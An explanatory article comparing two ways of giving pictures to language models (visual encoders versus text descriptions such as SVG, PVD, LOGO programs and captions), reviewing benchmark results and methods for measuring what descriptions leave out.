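# Turning images into text for language models: what is lost, and what visual input supplies

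## The two routes from a picture to a language model's answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It represents each token, a short piece of text, as a vector (a list of numbers). A picture is a grid of coloured pixels, so it has to be converted before the model can answer a question about it. There are two established ways to do this. One is to add a visual encoder, a second network that turns the image into vectors the language model can process alongside the words of the question. A language model with a visual encoder is called a vision-language model. The other way is to describe the picture in text and give the language model only that text. The text can be a caption or a symbolic description, which is structured text that stands for the image, such as a list of shapes with coordinates.

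The choice of route matters most for images whose meaning depends on exact positions, such as diagrams, charts, mazes and screen layouts. A simple example shows most of the difficulties. A drawing 256 pixels wide and 256 high contains two black line segments that start from the same point. One runs horizontally to the right, and the other rises to the right at an angle of about 58 degrees. A person who looks at the drawing and is asked "is this angle acute or obtuse?" answers "acute" at once.

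### From pixels to vectors, or from pixels to text

On the encoder route, the software first cuts the image into small square patches, and the visual encoder computes a vector for each patch. A further small network, the connector, converts these vectors to the length that the language model expects, and in some models it also merges neighbouring ones. The software then lays the results out in a row and joins them to the vectors of the question, and the language model predicts an answer from the combined sequence. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one expression:

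$$\mathrm{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\,\phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\sigma$ the question, $\psi$ the visual encoder, $\phi$ the step that turns text into vectors, CONN the connector, FLAT the step that joins the vectors into one sequence, and LM the language model.

Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model family, turns each cell of 32 × 32 pixels into one vector, according to *CueClash* (2026), a study of how such models judge depth. The drawing of the angle, at its original size, would become 64 vectors, most of them for blank paper. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three intermediate layers of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so the language model receives more than the connector's output. Llama 3.2 and some other models use attention layers instead of this kind of connector to link image and text.

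Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Descriptive Language Model for Vector Graphics Reasoning*, built a system for the other route. A rule-based tracing program converts the pixels into SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes an image as paths with coordinates and colours. GPT-4 read raw SVG poorly, so Wang and colleagues trained a smaller language model to translate each path into Primal Visual Description (PVD), a text format that lists the basic shapes in an image with their positions, sizes and colours. The list then goes into the prompt together with the question. For the example drawing, with positions in pixels counted from the top left corner, it would amount to this:

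- line segment from (50, 170) to (210, 170), black
- line segment from (50, 170) to (120, 60), black

Both conversions can happen before anyone asks a question. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, the encoder's vectors do not depend on the prompt, and PVD has the same form for every task. A person can read the list and check it against the drawing, but researchers need experiments to find out what the encoder's vectors contain.

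### Same information, different work

The most useful terms for comparing the two routes come from Larkin and Simon (1987). *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* examines why people solve some problems more easily from a diagram than from sentences that state the same facts. It calls two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer the same things from both. They are also computationally equivalent if the inferences that are quick and easy to make from one are quick and easy to make from the other.

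Simon had used a small example some years earlier, which Waszek (2023) retells in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*. In a rectangle ABCD, the side AB is twice as long as BC, E is the midpoint of AB, and F is the midpoint of CD. The problem is to determine whether the lines EF and AC cross inside the rectangle. Working from the text, one can place A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (2, 1) and D at (0, 1). Then E is (1, 0) and F is (1, 1), so EF consists of the points with x = 1 and y between 0 and 1. The diagonal AC follows y = x/2, so it meets EF at (1, ½). Anyone who sketches the figure can see the crossing without these steps, even though the sketch adds no facts to the text.

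Larkin and Simon attribute part of the saving to easier search. A text lists facts in a single sequence, whereas a diagram organizes them by their location in the plane, so facts needed together are often close together. In their example, a mechanics problem with three pulleys and two weights, solving from a list took seven inferences and 138 inspections of list items. When the same facts were organized by location, each new inference used facts at the current location or next to it, which eliminated almost all the search. The figure of 138 depends on a deliberately simple rule for moving through the list, and it illustrates the mechanism rather than measuring human performance. The other part of the saving comes from recognition, since a reader can immediately see a maximum or a break in the curve on a graph but not in a table of the same coordinates.

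Larkin and Simon assumed that the human eye makes such perceptual inferences with almost no effort, and they stated that a diagram helps only a user who has the right processes for it. Waszek adds that the comparison between representations holds only for a particular way of using them, and that a novice and an expert use the same geometrical figure differently. A visual encoder may not have the abilities of a human eye. The drawing of the angle and its two lines of coordinates both contain the information needed to answer the question, but which is easier to use depends on the model.

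### What a conversion can and cannot add

Information theory sets a ceiling on what any description can contain. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowledge of $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the correct answer, and $t(X)$ a description made from the image alone. The data-processing inequality then states:

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

The description cannot contain more information about the answer than the image does. Suppose half the drawings in a large set show acute angles and half show obtuse ones. Before seeing a drawing, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about which kind of angle it shows. The drawing removes all of that uncertainty, and so do sufficiently exact coordinates. The caption "two lines meeting at a point" removes none of it, because it fits every drawing in the set.

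The encoder's vectors have the same limit, since the encoder also computes them from the image. The limit doesn't apply to text with a separate origin, such as the drawing program from which a picture was rendered. That program may contain coordinates that were rounded off in the pixels, or a shape hidden behind another one.

It is tempting to conclude that the picture must always be the better input. That does not follow, because mutual information takes no account of the work needed to extract the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation one could decrypt it, so in Shannon's theory it is as informative as the plain text, though a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Their alternative starts from $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction methods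 that a particular observer has available:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average prediction loss that any method in the set can reach without the input, and the second is the lowest any of them can reach with it. Processing the input can increase this quantity. Decrypting a message increases it for the reader, and a good description of a picture may increase it for a language model.

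In the angle task of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, classified 63 of 100 angles correctly from the image alone and 90 when it also received the PVD text. The text was derived from the same image, so it could not have added any information about the answer that the image lacked. The prompt that accompanied the text also specified which angle was meant, so the coordinates may not account for all of the improvement. With the same addition, the older GPT-4V went from 58 to 55, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

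Newer models show the same tendency. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten vision-language models two kinds of problem, each as text and as an image. The models had to find the parity of a function from a formula or a plotted curve, and the maximum flow through a network from a table of connections or a drawn graph. They scored higher with text than with the image in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, by a median of 13.7 points for functions and 31.6 for networks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 97% of the network problems from the table and 73% from the drawing. I would put more weight on the network results, because the table and the graph contain the same facts, while a plot shows a curve only over a limited range and at limited resolution. All these runs had extended reasoning switched off.

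### The assumptions a picture brings with it

Although text often does better, the usual reason given for using a picture is that it supplies an inductive bias. This is an assumption built into a learner or its input that makes the learner favour some answers before it has seen the evidence. For example, a program that fits only straight lines to data has a strong inductive bias. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because a finite set of examples is always compatible with many different rules.

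For images, the relevant assumptions are that nearby points belong together, that a shape stays the same when someone moves or resizes it, and that position has two dimensions. A list of coordinates builds in none of these assumptions. Two points that touch in a crowded drawing may be hundreds of tokens apart in its description. If the example angle moves 40 pixels to the right and 40 down, every number in its description changes, although it is still the same angle. The list also has only one dimension, and its order is whatever the describing program produced. A language model can make up for all this, but only through training or calculation.

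Wang and colleagues say that visual input also helps with understanding the question. A viewer takes it for granted that the shared point is the vertex and that the segments are rays going outwards from it. Tests are needed to show whether visual encoders supply such advantages. There is some reason for caution, because this route also ends in a row of vectors, and the two-dimensional layout is preserved only as far as the model encodes position in them.

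### How a description fails

Sometimes the text leaves out the fact that is needed. The caption about two lines meeting at a point does not give their directions, and reasoning cannot recover them. Structured formats also leave things out. PVD has nine types of shape but no semicircle, so Wang and colleagues found that their translator labeled semicircles as ellipses. Their system also discards paths that change the picture very little, which removes noise and occasionally a small object.

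In other cases the description is complete but the reference is ambiguous. The example gives exact endpoints for both segments but does not say which angle "this angle" refers to. The lines through the segments form angles of 58 and 122 degrees, and a reader who treats the segments as undirected lines cannot tell which one is meant. More precise coordinates would not resolve the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues dealt with it by rewording the question.

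Some facts are also contained in a description but take many steps to derive. Once it is clear which angle is meant, a short calculation on the coordinates shows whether it is acute. A maze is harder because the model must work out which cells connect from the listed endpoints of the walls, then find a route, all without making a mistake.

Researchers often sort wrong answers into only two classes. A perception error comes from misreading the image or from a description that lacks information the question needs. A reasoning error is a wrong answer given even though the description contained that information. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two by redrawing the picture from its description and having a person judge whether the redrawn picture was enough to answer the question. They list the ambiguous angle under reasoning errors. This seems to me a little unfair, because the person could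 apply the usual conventions for reading drawings, while the model had only a list. Ambiguity is better treated as a separate class.

### What the encoder route loses

The encoder route also loses information, though the losses are harder to identify precisely. Li and colleagues studied the connector in three open-weight models. LLaVA keeps all 576 patch vectors of an image, Qwen2.5-VL merges them into 144, and Idefics2 compresses them into 64. For each image, they listed the other images with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2 and about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL.

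A change in an image's nearest neighbours after the connector does not always mean that information was lost. In a test that searched for pictures of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL found a match among its first five results 26% of the time after the connector, compared with 12% before it, while the other two models got worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be called a discrepancy instead of a loss. For a more informative measurement, they trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The patches it reconstructed badly tended to be the ones that mattered when a model answered wrongly. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number, and several of the badly reconstructed patches were in the part of the image that held the answer.

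In 2024 Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors inside LLaVA and found that these did poorly at comparing the lengths of two segments, and that features for such fine distinctions became less usable after the connector. They suspected the training material, which is mostly captions and everyday questions that do little to train a model to retain exact positions. A later model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, retains much more detail about lines and angles. In a similar test described in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), a linear readout recovered the tilt of a line with an average error of 2.2 degrees at the end of the encoder and 2.4 degrees after the connector. When asked which dot in a row the line pointed to, the model was off by four to six dots, while the readout was off by less than one. The test used only 68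 images, but that precision would be more than enough to tell 58 degrees from an obtuse angle.

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports a comparable gap for diagrams. A linear readout could recover the diagrams' properties from inside the encoder even where the model's predictions failed. But some detail fades earlier, within the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), which examined how models perceive slanted surfaces, reports that the geometric signal in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is richest around layer 18, in the middle of the network, and weaker in the final output.

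## Choosing a form of description

The format of a text description determines which facts reach the language model and how much work the model must do to use them. This section compares the usual formats using a picture 90 pixels wide and 90 high. The picture shows the black outline of a triangle with corners at (15, 75), (75, 75) and (15, 15), and a red dot of radius 5 centred at (65, 25). Positions are again measured from the top left corner. The question is whether the dot lies inside the triangle.

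### One picture in six formats

A caption could be "a black triangle with a red dot to its upper right". This tells the reader where the dot is, but only because the writer happened to mention it. "A triangle and a red dot" is just as correct but omits the dot's position. Neither caption includes the fact that the triangle has a right angle and two equal sides. Captions are short and suit questions about what a picture shows, but the writer has to guess what the reader will want to know.

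SVG code for the same picture needs one line per object:

```
<path d="M15 75 L75 75 L15 15 Z" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
<circle cx="65" cy="25" r="5" fill="red"/>
```

In the path, M moves the pen to a point, L draws a straight line to the next one, and Z closes the shape. A browser can redraw the whole picture from this code, so nothing visible is missing, but finding the answer now takes a calculation. The long side of the triangle runs along the line x = y, and the interior lies below it, where y is greater than x. The dot has x = 65 and y = 25, so it is outside.

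A designer would write the code that way, but tracing software works from pixels and describes regions of uniform colour. It would turn the black outline into a thin closed band with an outer and an inner edge, and the dot into a loop of short curves. The redrawn picture would look the same, but the text would no longer contain the word "circle" or the radius. As *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) notes, the tracing program VTracer can break up an image as finely as the user likes. Finer tracing makes the code longer.

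PVD puts the names of the shapes back:

```
{"type": "triangle", "vertices": [[15, 75], [75, 75], [15, 15]],
 "color": [0, 0, 0], "style": "outlined shape"}
{"type": "circle", "center": [65, 25], "radius": 5,
 "color": [255, 0, 0], "style": "filled shape"}
```

Each entry now has a familiar name and labelled measurements, but the vocabulary is fixed and has no separate term for a letter of the alphabet or a colour gradient.

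A drawing program describes the picture by the steps that produce it. In the style of LOGO, a programming language whose commands steer a pen, the triangle becomes:

```
start at (15, 75), facing right
forward 60, left 135, forward 84.9, left 135, forward 60
```

The dot needs a separate command. This format makes the relations between successive strokes explicit, so the two equal sides appear in the text as the same number. Moving or rotating the triangle changes only the first line, unlike in a list of coordinates. But the text doesn't state the positions of the later corners, so the reader has to add up all the preceding moves to find one.

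For a character grid, one divides the picture into squares, here 10 pixels wide, and writes one character for each:

```
.........
.#.......
.##...R..
.#.#.....
.#..#....
.#...#...
.#....#..
.#######.
.........
```

A person can see at once that the dot (R) is outside. A language model receives the grid as a single sequence, so a square and the one directly below it are ten characters apart. The grid also loses details smaller than a square, and it is the same length however empty the picture is.

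An adjacency list records only which points have a connection. With A, B and C for the corners and D for the dot, it is:

```
A: B, C
B: A, C
C: A, B
D: none
```

A reader cannot answer the question from this list, because it also fits a picture with the dot inside the triangle. For a circuit or a flow chart, though, the connections are most of the content. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that work with code and images, similarly distinguishes a diagram's logic from its shapes and coordinates, and says that code for the diagram must preserve both.

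### Why raw SVG was not enough

Wang and colleagues developed PVD after trying plain SVG. In a preliminary experiment, models had to decide whether two line segments were equally long. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50%, no better than guessing, even after fine-tuning on the images. Its language model alone scored 99% after fine-tuning on SVG that VTracer had produced from the same images, so the coordinates contained the information the task needed. Without such fine-tuning, however, GPT-4 scored only 60% from the SVG.

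Fine-tuning a model for every task was impractical because nobody can write training questions for every task in advance, and a model trained on questions about one kind of picture may do poorly on another. The SVG code for crowded scenes was also very long. When asked to describe such a scene in full, the model fine-tuned to read SVG did worse on some items than GPT-4V, which worked from the image without extra training.

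The model that translates into PVD needs to be trained only once, because this step is the same in every task. Wang and colleagues call the complete system the Visually Descriptive Language Model (VDLM).

### How VDLM works

The SVG from VTracer may contain a large number of paths, many of them specks. A selection program goes through the paths in VTracer's order, roughly largest area first, and redraws the picture from the paths it has kept so far. It compares this partial picture with the full trace by summing the absolute differences between their pixels, and it skips any path that changes the sum too little.

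A fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, takes the remaining paths one at a time and writes one or more PVD entries for each. The nine shapes are circles, ellipses, rectangles, triangles, polygons, line segments, grids, paths and graphs. A PVD path is a chain of line segments that does not cross itself, while grids and graphs are sets of points with edges between them. Some other figures can be described as combinations of these shapes. In one example, the fine-tuned model described a star as two triangles, and GPT-4 correctly inferred that the figure was a star.

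The training data needed no human labels. A program drew random shapes, VTracer traced them, and each trace formed a pair with the PVD description that the program already had. Of the 160,000 pairs, 100,000 show a single shape. The other 60,000 show overlapping shapes of one colour, because tracing tends to merge such shapes into a single path and the translator has to learn to separate them. Random blur and pixel noise made some of the drawings less perfect. Training used the ordinary loss for language models:

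$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(d_i\mid s,\,d_{<i})$$

Here $s$ is the SVG path, $d_i$ is the $i$-th token of the correct PVD text, $d_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The loss is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Training took 16 hours on four GPUs.

The reasoner, the model that answers from the finished list, gets no further training. It can be a text-only model or a vision-language model that also receives the image.

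### What the description was worth in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested VDLM on nine tasks with 100 items each. The tasks were angle classification, length comparison, three kinds of question about coloured shapes from the Shapeworld dataset, statements about shapes in boxes, geometric concepts to learn from two examples, and mazes of two sizes. All the reasoners date from late 2023 or the first half of 2024, so the scores are history. Accuracy in per cent was:

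| Task | GPT-4V, image | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tasks | 53.0 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 76.9 |
| Length comparison | 64 | 57 | 95 | 95 |
| Shapeworld, position, two objects | 77 | 97 | 78 | 91 |
| Shapeworld, position, more objects | 60 | 82 | 63 | 82 |
| Shapeworld, superlatives | 61 | 92 | 80 | 82 |

With the description alone, a text-only model did as well on average as GPT-4o did with the image, but the two differed widely on individual tasks. The text-only model was far better at comparing lengths, while GPT-4o was better on all three Shapeworld tasks. Adding the description to the image lowered GPT-4o's score on two of the Shapeworld tasks, mainly because the translator had misread shapes.

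The prompts also differed. For length comparison, the prompt with the description allowed a 5% error in the measurements, while the prompt with the image only asked whether the lines were equal. That allowance suited the test because unequal lines always differed by more than 15%.

The benefit also depended on the model doing the reasoning. LLaVA gained nothing from the extra text, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that a model must already reason well about text to use PVD. On questions about what an icon showed, its colours or its use, GPT-4o scored 72.6% with the image alone and 74.3% with the image and the text, a difference too small to mean much with 100 items in each of the three categories.

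### When the description is perfect

VDLM's scores depend on both the quality of the extracted description and the reasoner's ability to use it. Using pictures that come with their original drawing programs removes the effect of extraction quality. In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) used Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 puzzles that a computer drew from LOGO-style programs. Each puzzle has six positive examples that follow a hidden rule, six negative examples that do not, and a query picture to classify, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In free-form puzzles, the rule is a sequence of strokes. In basic puzzles, it is a type of shape or a combination of types. The remaining puzzles use shapes that people designed.

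Vaishnav and Tammet gave 12 open-weight language models the true programs for all 13 pictures in each of 2,000 puzzles, and no images. A typical command is `line_normal_0.424-0.875`, where the first number is the length and the second is the turn. A value of 0.5 means straight ahead and 0.875 means 135 degrees to the left. The main results, again in per cent, were:

| Input | Models | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
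|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.2 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| Programs | 12 language models | 78.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Programs in English | the same 12 | 79.3 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Programs and the rule itself | the same 12 | 79.3 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| "Visual baseline" | 4 vision-language models | 62.6 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Programs and the query image | the same 4 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

Vaishnav and Tammet conclude from the first two rows that the main obstacle is how models represent images, not how they reason. Phi-4-Reasoning had the best score, 96.2% on free-form puzzles. But no system had extracted these programs from pixels, and Vaishnav and Tammet call the result a diagnostic upper bound. The gap in the table also involves a change in both input and model, because the images went only to Gemini-2.5-Flash and the programs only to 12 other models.

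The last two rows avoid that problem because they cover the same four models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Llama3), and in this comparison the gain disappears. When given programs together with the query image, the models scored 0.2 points lower than the baseline on free-form puzzles, 1.8 lower on basic ones and 0.7 higher on human-designed ones.

It is unclear what the baseline was, because the main table and the list of prompts label it as visual, but the appendix discussion calls it symbolic-only. If the baseline models received images, programs plus one image were no better than images. If they received programs, the two rows show only that adding the query image did not help, and do not compare programs with images. Neither reading supports a large advantage for programs in matched models.

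The study gives no combined figure for the four models with programs alone, but it gives individual scores for all of them except LLaVA-Llama3. The other three averaged 75.2, 65.9 and 63.8% with programs alone, and 66.8, 57.0 and 61.1% when the prompt also included the query image. The wording of the prompt differed too, so the image may not have caused the drop.

If the baseline did use images and LLaVA-Llama3 scored at chance, as it did in the grounded conditions, the other three models would have averaged about 67, 59 and 60% on the images. Programs alone would then add roughly 8, 6 and 4 points, instead of the 28, 19 and 11 in the headline comparison.

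### Were the models working out the figures?

Vaishnav and Tammet also tested whether the models used the structure of the programs or only their vocabulary. With intact programs, the nine models with published scores for this test averaged 78.7% on free-form puzzles and 67.8% on basic ones. Shuffling the strokes of the query program lowered these averages to 57.5% and 64.1%.

This shows that order matters, especially in free-form puzzles, but not that the models worked out what the figures look like. A free-form rule is a sequence of strokes, so a model could compare the query's text with the positive programs without forming any idea of the shapes. Shuffling the strokes would spoil that comparison too. It also changes the figure the program draws, so the original label may no longer be correct.

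The other control assigned the 12 examples to the positive and negative groups at random. Accuracy fell only to 69.3% on free-form puzzles and 59.9% on basic ones, so the models kept about two thirds of their free-form margin over guessing even though the prompt no longer contained a meaningful division into groups. Vaishnav and Tammet point out that the mixed groups can still happen to share some other regularity with the query. Answering "positive" whenever the query resembles several of the examples would also keep accuracy above guessing, because true positives resemble one another whichever group they are in. The models did favour "positive" answers. With intact free-form programs, they classified 98.5% of positive queries correctly but only 61.4% of negative ones.

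The English versions of the programs may misplace the turns. One printed program starts with lines of 0.300, 0.424 and 0.300 and codes for straight ahead, left 135 degrees and left 135 degrees. If the pen turns before it draws each line, the three lines form a right-angled triangle, which is part of that puzzle's concept. The English text puts each turn after its line, so a reader who followed it exactly would draw the first two lines as one straight line and get no triangle. The English versions scored about as well as the programs. If they all have this fault, that is another clue that the models were comparing lists of steps, which would still work with misplaced turns, rather than reconstructing the figures, which would not.

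Finally, telling the models the rule raised accuracy by only about one point on free-form and basic puzzles, and by almost nothing on human-designed ones, so finding the rule was evidently not the main difficulty. Even with an exact program and the rule, the models reached only 61% on human-designed shapes, so some part of checking the rule against the program remained hard. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the program may be informationally equivalent to the picture for these questions without being computationally equivalent to it.

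### How well language models read graphics code

SGP-Bench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is a larger test of this ability that covers everyday objects as well as abstract figures. The model receives only a picture's code and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, each with four options. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the rendered pictures, and people checked them. There are 4,340 questions on 1,085 SVG files and 2,400 on programs for computer-aided design (CAD).

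The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 67.4% of the SVG questions and 74.2% of the CAD questions correctly. On the SVG questions, it scored 89% for colour, which is often written in the code as a word or number, and 76% for shape. It scored only 58% for counting and about 50% for identifying the whole object.

Many SVG files are on the web, so the models might have seen some of them in training. Qiu and colleagues therefore shifted and rotated the pictures slightly by rewriting the coordinates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 67.0% after shifts, and 64.9% after shifts and rotations. Memorized files are therefore an unlikely explanation for its performance. The results also suggest that, although moving a picture changes its coordinates, this did little harm here.

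Handwritten digits were much harder. Qiu and colleagues wrote 1,000 of them as SVG paths and asked GPT-4o to identify each one. It got 13% right, and chance is 10%. The code had no separate parts with recognizable roles, and each stroke was a closed loop around the ink, so even a "1" was a long thin loop. Traced SVG has the same properties, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues needed a translator.

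Code worked better than the image itself when a picture resembled a familiar illusion. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. Qiu and colleagues drew a version in which one of the two really was larger. OpenAI's o1 gave the wrong answer from the image but the right one from the code, even when it had translated the image into code itself. This is a single example, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved similarly on a different illusion.

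Models have since improved, mostly at identifying objects and counting. In *InternVL3.5* (2025), the technical report for an open-weight model family, GPT-5 scores 77.5% on the SVG questions of SGP-Bench, including 67.8% for identifying objects and 72.6% for counting. GPT-5's score for colour, 91.7%, was barely higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's the year before.

Accuracy depends heavily on the length and complexity of the code. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorted 300 icons into three levels by their number of paths and control points and their use of complex commands. On four-option questions about visible properties, GPT-4o scored 83% at the easy level, 36% at the medium level and 42% at the hard level, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80%, 47% and 33%. Claude's scores on what the icons meant or were for fell much less, from 78% to 71%.

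*Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) put similar questions to newer models, using 300 SVG files from a design collection. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 84.7% of the questions about visible properties and 93.7% of those about meaning, while Gemini 3.1 scored 87.0% and 90.0%. The files differ from those of Chen and colleagues, so the scores do not measure progress directly. In both studies, though, recent models were better at inferring a picture's subject from code than its visible properties, which weakens the case for choosing SVG for its precision. Both models also made mistakes when they had to edit the code to rotate and scale an object in the same step.

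Training can help models connect code with appearance. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on descriptions of rendered programs, which raised its SVG score from about 47% to 51%. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) trained one model to turn images into SVG and SVG into images. This model did better than models trained on only one of these tasks, and it answered questions about unseen pictures from their code more accurately. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training open models to write SVG from verbal requests took them from unrecognizable drawings to the level of the best proprietary models.

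### True code and recovered code

All these reading tests start from the original code, but many users have only the pixels, and models differ widely in how well they recover code from them. *Graphic-Design-Bench* measured this with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. Pictures redrawn from the models' SVG scored 0.918 for GPT-5.4, 0.744 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.695 for Gemini 3.1. The originals were SVG graphics, which should make them a favourable case.

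*VCode* (2025) used a test closer to the purpose of a description. Models converted images to SVG code, and a vision-language model then answered questions about the redrawn pictures. The leading models of the time struggled to produce faithful code. People also answered worse from the redrawn pictures than from the originals, so the conversion caused at least some of the errors.

Giving a model the original source of an image, when it exists, is safer than giving it code recovered from the image. The source might be the SVG file of an icon, the script behind a chart or the connection list of a circuit. Recovered code can look plausible but lack a detail that a question depends on.

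## Measuring what the description left out

A user who has only the pixels needs to find gaps in the description before they cause wrong answers. The user can redraw the picture from the description and compare it with the original, have a model answer questions from the description alone, or check whether a model answers worse from its own description than from the image. Each test misses some losses that another would reveal.

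### Redrawing the picture

A program can turn SVG or PVD back into a picture, and any visible difference from the original indicates a fault in the description. Wang and colleagues redrew pictures from their PVD text and scored their similarity to the originals in three ways.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) works on pixels. It moves a small window across both pictures and compares brightness, contrast and pattern at each position:

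$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean brightness of the two windows, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average of the scores for all windows.

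For each of the other two scores, a visual encoder turns both pictures into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. One encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with their captions, so its score mostly reflects what a picture shows. The other, DINOv2, was trained on images without captions, and its vectors tend to retain more about shape and layout. Wang and colleagues had turned to text partly because encoders like CLIP often lose fine detail, so a high CLIP score is weak evidence that a description kept it.

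The redrawn pictures scored about 0.89 on all three measures. Across the nine tasks, accuracy was higher where similarity was higher, and correctly answered items also tended to have better redrawings. Similarity is therefore a useful rough guide, although crowded pictures could produce the same pattern because they are harder both to describe and to reason about.

Because SSIM is averaged over the whole picture, it can hide the loss of an important detail. Suppose a description of the triangle and red dot from the previous section omits the dot. With windows of 11 × 11 pixels, a common choice, fewer than 7% of the windows would touch the place where the dot was. All the others would match perfectly, so SSIM would stay above 0.93, although nobody could tell whether the dot was inside the triangle. Conversely, if a description shifts a thin outline by three pixels, the old and new lines no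 longer overlap and SSIM falls, but most answers to questions about the picture stay the same.

Wang and colleagues therefore also examined ten wrong answers per task by hand. Outside multi-step tasks such as mazes, most of the failures came from perception errors. Some of these errors are easy to see in a redrawing, such as the semicircles that had turned into ellipses. But a pixel-based score is a poor way to find the very small objects that the selection program drops, because that program also uses pixel differences to decide what to skip.

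In other pictures, a line cut a circle exactly, and the translator placed the line slightly off. The program that drew the training pictures had positioned each shape independently, so the translator had little chance to learn exact alignments. The redrawing looks almost right, but the task is to learn geometric concepts from two examples, and the alignment may be the whole concept. On this task, GPT-4 scored 63% from the description, and GPT-4o scored 71% from the image.

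### Answering questions from the description alone

Redrawing is less useful for captions, because an image generator would have to invent whatever the caption omits. Another method is to write questions about the picture and have a language model answer them from the caption. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions on 657 images. The images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots.

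The benchmark has about 50 questions per image, so it covers many details that a caption writer would not expect to matter. Experts started from drafts by GPT-5 and listed 69 kinds of information that such images should supply, and three OpenAI models wrote questions about them. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, then tried each question ten times without the image, and Yang and colleagues discarded the questions it answered correctly too often. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the remaining questions against the images, and people reviewed those where the models disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer.

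Qwen2.5-72B also reads the captions and answers the questions. For most questions it can choose "cannot answer from the caption", and the score for a question with $K$ ordinary options is:

$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{for a wrong answer}\\ \tfrac{1}{K}+0.05 & \text{for "cannot answer"}\end{cases}$$

With four options, "cannot answer" scores 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that a guess scores on average. A caption therefore loses fewer points for omitting a detail than for getting it wrong.

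GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the answers came from each model's captions instead:

| Author of the captions | Photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Robot scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
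| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

A model that answers well from images does not necessarily write useful captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions.

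Omissions explain only part of the drop. Each captioning model answered the questions from the images, while Qwen2.5-72B answered them from the captions, so some errors may come from Qwen misreading the captions. Most questions are also in the benchmark because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered them correctly from the image, which partly explains those models' high starting scores.

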